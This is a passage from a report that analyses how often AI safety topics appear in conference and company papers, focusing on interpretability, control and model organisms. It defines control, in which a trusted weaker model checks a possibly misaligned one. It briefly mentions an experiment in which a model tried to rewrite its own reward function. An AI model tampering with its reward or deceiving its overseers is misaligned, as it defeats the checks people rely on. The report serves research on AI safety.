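Growth rates are more sensitive to omitted work because the counts start so low. Adding ten articles from Distill and similar sites to Silva's 19 interpretability papers for 2020 would reduce the growth factor from 22 to 14, if the 2025 count stayed the same. The other safety topics started from only 15 papers, and even a small selection of Alignment Forum posts would far outnumber those. The finding that interpretability grew more slowly than other frontier safety topics therefore applies to conferences, and it might not hold if posts were counted.

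### Control and model organisms

Among the 2,328 safety papers in the conference data, the Tracker found only nine on control and five on model organisms. Control is the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is misaligned, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check its work. A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a fault such as deception, so that they can study it and test remedies.

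The labels may be part of the explanation. A paper on catching a deceptive model, for example, could reasonably go under monitoring (53 papers) or scheming and deception (34) instead. Delaney and colleagues met the same overlap in an experiment where a model tried to rewrite its own reward function. They treated it as power-seeking but also related to model organisms. Still, the four topics together come to 101 papers, or 4% of the Tracker's total, so relabelling could not make either of the two a large topic at these conferences.

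Both topics were also rare in the company papers, with none on control and one on model organisms. Those data include papers from company websites and arXiv, so the conferences' choice of papers can't be the only reason the topics were rare. But the data end in July 2024 and leave out the universities and non-profit groups where Delaney and colleagues say control research was taking place. They expected companies to have little incentive to take up research on model organisms in the future, but did not make the same prediction for control.

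A direct test would start from a list of control and model-organism studies, including forum posts and reports, compiled by people who work on them. A researcher would then record whether each study reached a conference and, if so, which topic the Tracker gave it. If most had never appeared at a conference, the low counts would mainly reflect where this work is published, but if most had appeared under other topics, the counts would be low because of how the Tracker labels papers.
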